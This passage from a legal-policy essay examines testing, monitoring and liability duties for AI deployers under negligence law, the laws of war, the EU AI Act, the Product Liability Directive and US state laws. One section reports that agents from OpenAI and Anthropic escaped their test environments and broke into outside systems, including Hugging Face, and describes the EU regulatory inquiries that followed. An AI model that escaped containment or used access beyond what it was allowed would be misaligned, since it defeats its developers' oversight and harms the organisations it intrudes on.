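The third problem, the one Parchomovsky and Stein identified, is that a floor listing particular tests would still penalise a hospital that replaced one of them with something better. A court can largely avoid this by asking what the customary test is for. If other hospitals check old records to estimate how often the software underrates a serious illness, a hospital that estimated this equally well in another way has met the floor. The hospital should have to prove that its method was as good, because it has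 the records and the patient doesn't.

An organisation's own written rules can also become a rough minimum standard. Courts in Hurwitz and Lu's survey sometimes admitted a company's internal standards as evidence. If a hospital's policy promises 3,000 test cases but the hospital runs only 300 because the contract was late, an injured patient could use the policy as strong evidence against it. Managers may respond by writing vaguer policies. A court can discourage this by also treating the lack of any testing rule as evidence of carelessness.

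### State practice and what is feasible in war

Armies can also cite custom, and unlike industry practice, state practice can create binding customary law. If most armies fielded targeting software after a week of testing, they might argue that "feasible precautions" required only a week.

The argument from custom fails, first because feasibility depends on what an army is able to do, whatever its habits. The International Court of Justice explained in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that when a state breaks a rule, others should generally treat its conduct as a breach of the rule and not as the start of a new one. An army that quietly skips tests isn't claiming a legal right to skip them, so its neglect doesn't create one. Few governments would want to claim publicly that the law lets them attack targets they could easily have checked.

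States that have joined a treaty can influence its meaning through their later practice, but only if that practice shows that they agree on the interpretation. The United States isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, so its practice doesn't count under this rule, though it does count towards customary law.

A lack of practice can still stop a new duty from forming. So few countries review new weapons that Buchan doubts states outside the treaty have a customary duty to do so. States that joined the treaty remain bound, however many of them ignore the rule. Similarly, widespread neglect of testing makes it hard to argue that customary law contains a separate duty to test AI for, say, three months, but it doesn't weaken the existing duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

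Military practice has one legitimate use in this argument, as evidence of what is possible. If one air force compares recent satellite images with old ones before each planned strike, another with similar equipment will struggle to argue that it couldn't do the same. The other tugs' radios were evidence in much the same way. It would be unfair to use this evidence against a poorer force without satellites.

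International lawyers sometimes come closer to *Bolam*. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing suggested judging whether civilian harm was excessive from the viewpoint of a "reasonable military commander". Officers would naturally look to what other officers do. This approach may be sensible for weighing a bridge's military value, which takes military experience, but it is less suitable for deciding whether someone should have checked a database, which an outsider can judge well.

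An army's own procedures are the hardest evidence for it to rebut. The United States could hardly claim that checking newer images of the school in Minab was infeasible when its officers were already supposed to make such checks. The instruction to field new AI models within 30 days doesn't change this, because a government's self-imposed deadline doesn't make a longer test impossible.

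## Legislation: testing, monitoring and fallback duties already written into law

Where an industry has no settled practice, a legislature can set the standard. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have tried to do this for AI since 2024, and some of their laws bind deployers as well as developers. Most of these laws require a process, such as supervising the system or writing an impact assessment. None of the main laws specifies how many cases a deployer must test or what error rate it may accept. During 2026, lawmakers postponed or repealed some of the most demanding duties.

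### What the EU's AI Act requires of deployers

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers uses listed in an annex, including hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, so it includes the hospital's software. The second covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

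The deployer's main duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. A deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the developer's instructions for use;
- assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee the system;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose;
- monitor the system as the instructions describe, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months;
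- suspend the system, and tell the developer and the regulator, if it has reason to think that normal use may endanger people;
- report a serious incident, such as a death, immediately.

The duty to suspend use is the clearest fallback rule on this list. A hospital that finds its software often underrates sepsis can't keep using it while the vendor prepares a fix. Article 26 doesn't require hospitals to practise working without the software, but one that hasn't practised may find it very hard to stop using it.

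Nothing on the list requires a deployer to test the system before using it. A hospital could meet the duty on input data by checking that its records are complete, without comparing the software's advice with what happened to the patients. Local validation is compulsory only if the developer includes it in the instructions, which the deployer must follow. A developer that wants to sell quickly has little reason to add such a condition.

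The EU's AI Act places the testing duty on developers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked, shows that the duty remains. Developers must test a high-risk system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to its purpose. They must state its accuracy in the instructions and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. European hospitals should therefore receive some of the information that American hospitals can no longer count on after 28 December.

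The Act leaves the thresholds to the developer. A company could decide that its triage software may miss one seriously ill patient in 500, or one in 100,000, and argue that its choice was appropriate. The Act does set a number for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. A deployer generally can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though police and border authorities can be exempt. That rule is easy to write because it makes sense for nearly every such system, but error rates are harder. In the triage example, the cost-justified amount of testing doubled when the suspected fault became ten times rarer, so one number for all high-risk systems would be wrong for most of them.

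Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a listed system. This duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may harm, who will oversee it and what they will do if harm occurs. The last item is the closest the Act comes to requiring a written fallback plan. But the assessment need not contain any test results, and a deployer can sometimes reuse one that the developer wrote.

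A deployer also takes on the developer's full duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that uses a general-purpose chatbot to sort emergency patients would probably fall into the last category, and would then have to test the chatbot against thresholds it sets itself. The original developer must normally help, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system.

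The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it adds no duties for an army that buys targeting software.

### When the European duties start

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The legislators explained that the technical standards were late and that many countries had not yet set up the authorities that would check compliance. Triage software that is also a medical device could plausibly belong to both groups, so it is not entirely clear which date applies to it.

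The same amendment weakened a duty that already applies. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning enough knowledge to use AI responsibly, but now they must take measures to support its development. The legislators thought the stricter version didn't suit every organisation and burdened small companies. A duty to train staff doesn't require deployers to find out whether the training works, and there is little evidence that training makes people better at catching AI errors.

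The Act will cover systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore install triage software in November 2027, never change it significantly, and never be subject to the duties in Article 26. This gives private hospitals a reason to buy early and avoid major updates, including ones that would make the software safer.

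Ordinary negligence law applies in the meantime and will continue to apply afterwards. Article 26 leaves a deployer's other duties under national law in place, so a hospital that follows the system's instructions can still lose a lawsuit for failing to check old records. A breach of the Act would probably help the patient's case. Compliance would support the hospital's defence but not guarantee that it succeeds.

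### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives injured people a claim that doesn't depend on carelessness. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It defines software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so someone wrongly refused a loan by faulty software has no claim under it.

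A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Proving this about software is hard for a patient who has never seen the code or the test results, so the Directive helps in two ways. Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. The court must also presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

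- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules that exist to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the patient can have a defect, causation or both presumed by showing that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any presumption.

A developer that never tested has no test records to hand over, so the first presumption may not affect it, but it will have little evidence to rebut the others. Developers therefore have more reason to test and keep the results than they do under ordinary negligence law.

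The Directive also differs from negligence on the limits of testing. In negligence, liability depends on whether reasonable testing would have revealed the fault. Under the Directive, a developer escapes liability for an undiscovered defect only by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time made it impossible to discover. This defence doesn't mention cost, so it resembles the strict reading of "feasible", although a single rare error doesn't necessarily make a product defective. Following the law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

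Most hospitals buy their software, so they aren't manufacturers and still face only negligence claims. A hospital can become a manufacturer by developing software for its own use, or by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then putting it to use. A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and create or increase a hazard.

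Two cases show roughly when a hospital that changes a vendor's system becomes liable for it. If a vendor tells hospitals to train its sepsis model on their own patients, as Epic now does, the vendor probably remains responsible because it has consented to the change. If a hospital instead retrains adult triage software on children's records without asking the vendor, and uses it in a children's ward, the hospital would probably be liable for any resulting injury, even without proof of carelessness, unless it could show that the defect lay in a part it had not changed. Local tuning can improve a system, but hospitals would be wise to get the vendor's written agreement first.

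In *Veedfald* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that public funding did not exempt a Danish public hospital's owner from liability for a defective fluid the hospital had made, which ruined a kidney intended for transplant. A public hospital that argued it doesn't supply anything commercially would be raising a similar defence.

National parliaments have to write the Directive into their own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so and twelve other countries as having draft laws. The Directive doesn't affect negligence claims, and a hospital's carelessness doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. In 2022 the Commission also proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, which would have helped people suing deployers, but withdrew it in 2025.

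### How the Commission is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models bind developers. They already apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission's first inquiries concern the agents that got out of their test environments during the summer. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations.

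In October the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had found the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of annual sales.

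It isn't clear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies here. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for trying out a system on its intended task outside a laboratory, whereas an agent that escapes is doing something nobody intended. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption applies, the Act will cover a model once it is on the market but not the tests that may be the most dangerous part of its development.

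### Colorado's abandoned duty of care

Colorado came closest to writing reasonable care by AI deployers into an American statute. Its 2024 law, the first comprehensive state AI law, covered high-risk systems used in decisions about jobs, housing, health care, loans and similar matters. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats groups of people. Deployers also had to run risk-management programmes, assess the system's impact, tell people about its use, and let them correct errors and appeal.

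The duty was narrower than its name suggests, since triage software that missed heart attacks equally often in everyone would not have breached it. The law also did not specify a number of test cases. A deployer that completed the required steps would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. But only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so the presumption would not have protected the deployer against an injured patient's negligence claim.

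The duty never took effect, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the 2024 law's start date of 30 June. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the change partly to scrutiny from the federal government and from Polis. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. It requires transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the new law's start date as 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

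The new law does change who pays for a loss. Under the old one, a developer and a deployer could each be liable for the whole loss. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that each will now be liable only for its own share of the fault, and that developers are responsible only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract. A deployer that uses a tool for something else will therefore bear more of the risk, much as the driver did in the Key Largo crash. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that deployers can't use a contract to pass on responsibility for discrimination claims. Goodwin still expects businesses to rely on governance frameworks and standards to show reasonable care.

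### Other American rules

A federal health rule issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination requires hospitals, insurers and other deployers that receive federal health funding to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools supporting patient care that use race, sex, age, disability or a similar characteristic as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. They had until 1 May 2025 to comply. The health department said it would consider an organisation's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told it, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools.

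The rule requires care, not a particular result, and a search for suspect inputs can miss software that discriminates without using race. Researchers found in 2019 that a widely used American program gave Black patients less extra help than equally ill white patients because it used past health spending to predict need. Only a comparison of outcomes would reveal such a fault. The rule also becomes harder to follow once the model-card requirement ends.

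Several states refer to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in their laws. Montana requires organisations that let AI control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes the framework into account. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, or through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's guidance on generative AI. But the law mainly forbids deliberate abuses, such as using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and only the attorney general can enforce it. A hospital that carelessly skipped its tests would not have broken this law, and following NIST's guidance would not protect it from a patient's lawsuit. Law360's *State AI Safety Laws Raise New Liabilities For Healthcare Cos* quotes lawyers who warn health companies that use outside AI tools about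 new consumer protection liabilities.

Laws on the most advanced ("frontier") AI models bind only developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028. These laws address catastrophes and let each developer describe its own tests and thresholds. A hospital will therefore learn little from the published documents about how well a model recognises sepsis, though it may learn whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

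In autumn 2026 a bipartisan group of US senators went further, calling for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models when people misuse them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. Liability can encourage testing without specifying how much is enough, so courts would still have to decide that. Criminal liability might also make companies more wary of recording what their tests found.

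### Should compliance protect a deployer from lawsuits?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects an organisation from liability if it has taken specified steps. No general AI law in Europe or the United States gives deployers a safe harbour against negligence claims, but such rules exist in other fields. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business whose security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's for cybersecurity, has a defence to tort claims that poor security caused a data breach.

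American medical device law gives manufacturers stronger protection from lawsuits in return for more rigorous review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't bring state negligence claims over the design of a device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's full premarket approval, which involves a detailed review of the evidence on that device. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, usually by showing that they are similar to an existing product, and neither their makers nor the hospitals that use them get this protection.

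The best argument for extending such protection to deployers is that present law can discourage testing. A patient's lawyer can use a hospital's records against it, and jurors may punish it for weighing costs against safety. A hospital that could rely on its test results as a defence would have a reason to produce them. Managers would also know in advance what the law requires, so a small hospital might adopt a useful tool it would otherwise avoid.

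The case against the protection depends heavily on what a defendant must do to qualify for it. NIST's AI framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organisation decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, which is the question a jury answers in a negligence case. A hospital could write down that it accepts one serious miss in 500 patients, manage its software consistently with that figure, and have followed the framework. Protecting that hospital would let defendants set their own standard of care. NIST published the framework in January 2023, before companies widely used AI agents, so a statute that relied on it could also protect precautions designed for an earlier kind of system.

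If a hospital is protected from liability, the injured patient also bears the loss, unless the developer is liable or the state compensates them. The promised certainty may be modest, because a defendant has to prove that it "substantially" complied, and the two sides would call experts to argue about compliance instead of reasonable care.

Requiring a measured result would answer the first objection, because a hospital could no longer qualify by writing a policy. Suppose a legislature protected hospitals that had tested triage software on at least 3,000 of their own patients' records, had an independent reviewer check the outcomes, and found no serious miss. That test would almost always catch a fault that affects one patient in 500. But more than half the time it would miss a fault that affects one in 5,000, and the hospital would have no legal reason to look further.

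Legislators have milder options. Colorado's 2024 law would have created only a presumption of reasonable care, which the attorney general could have rebutted with evidence that the hospital's checks were poor. Connecticut's 2021 data security law protects businesses that follow a recognised framework from punitive damages, but not from compensatory damages. Connecticut's approach is the easiest to defend for AI because it rewards a hospital for testing and keeping honest records, removes the threat of a jury punishing it for having calculated the risks, and still lets the patient recover the cost of the injury.
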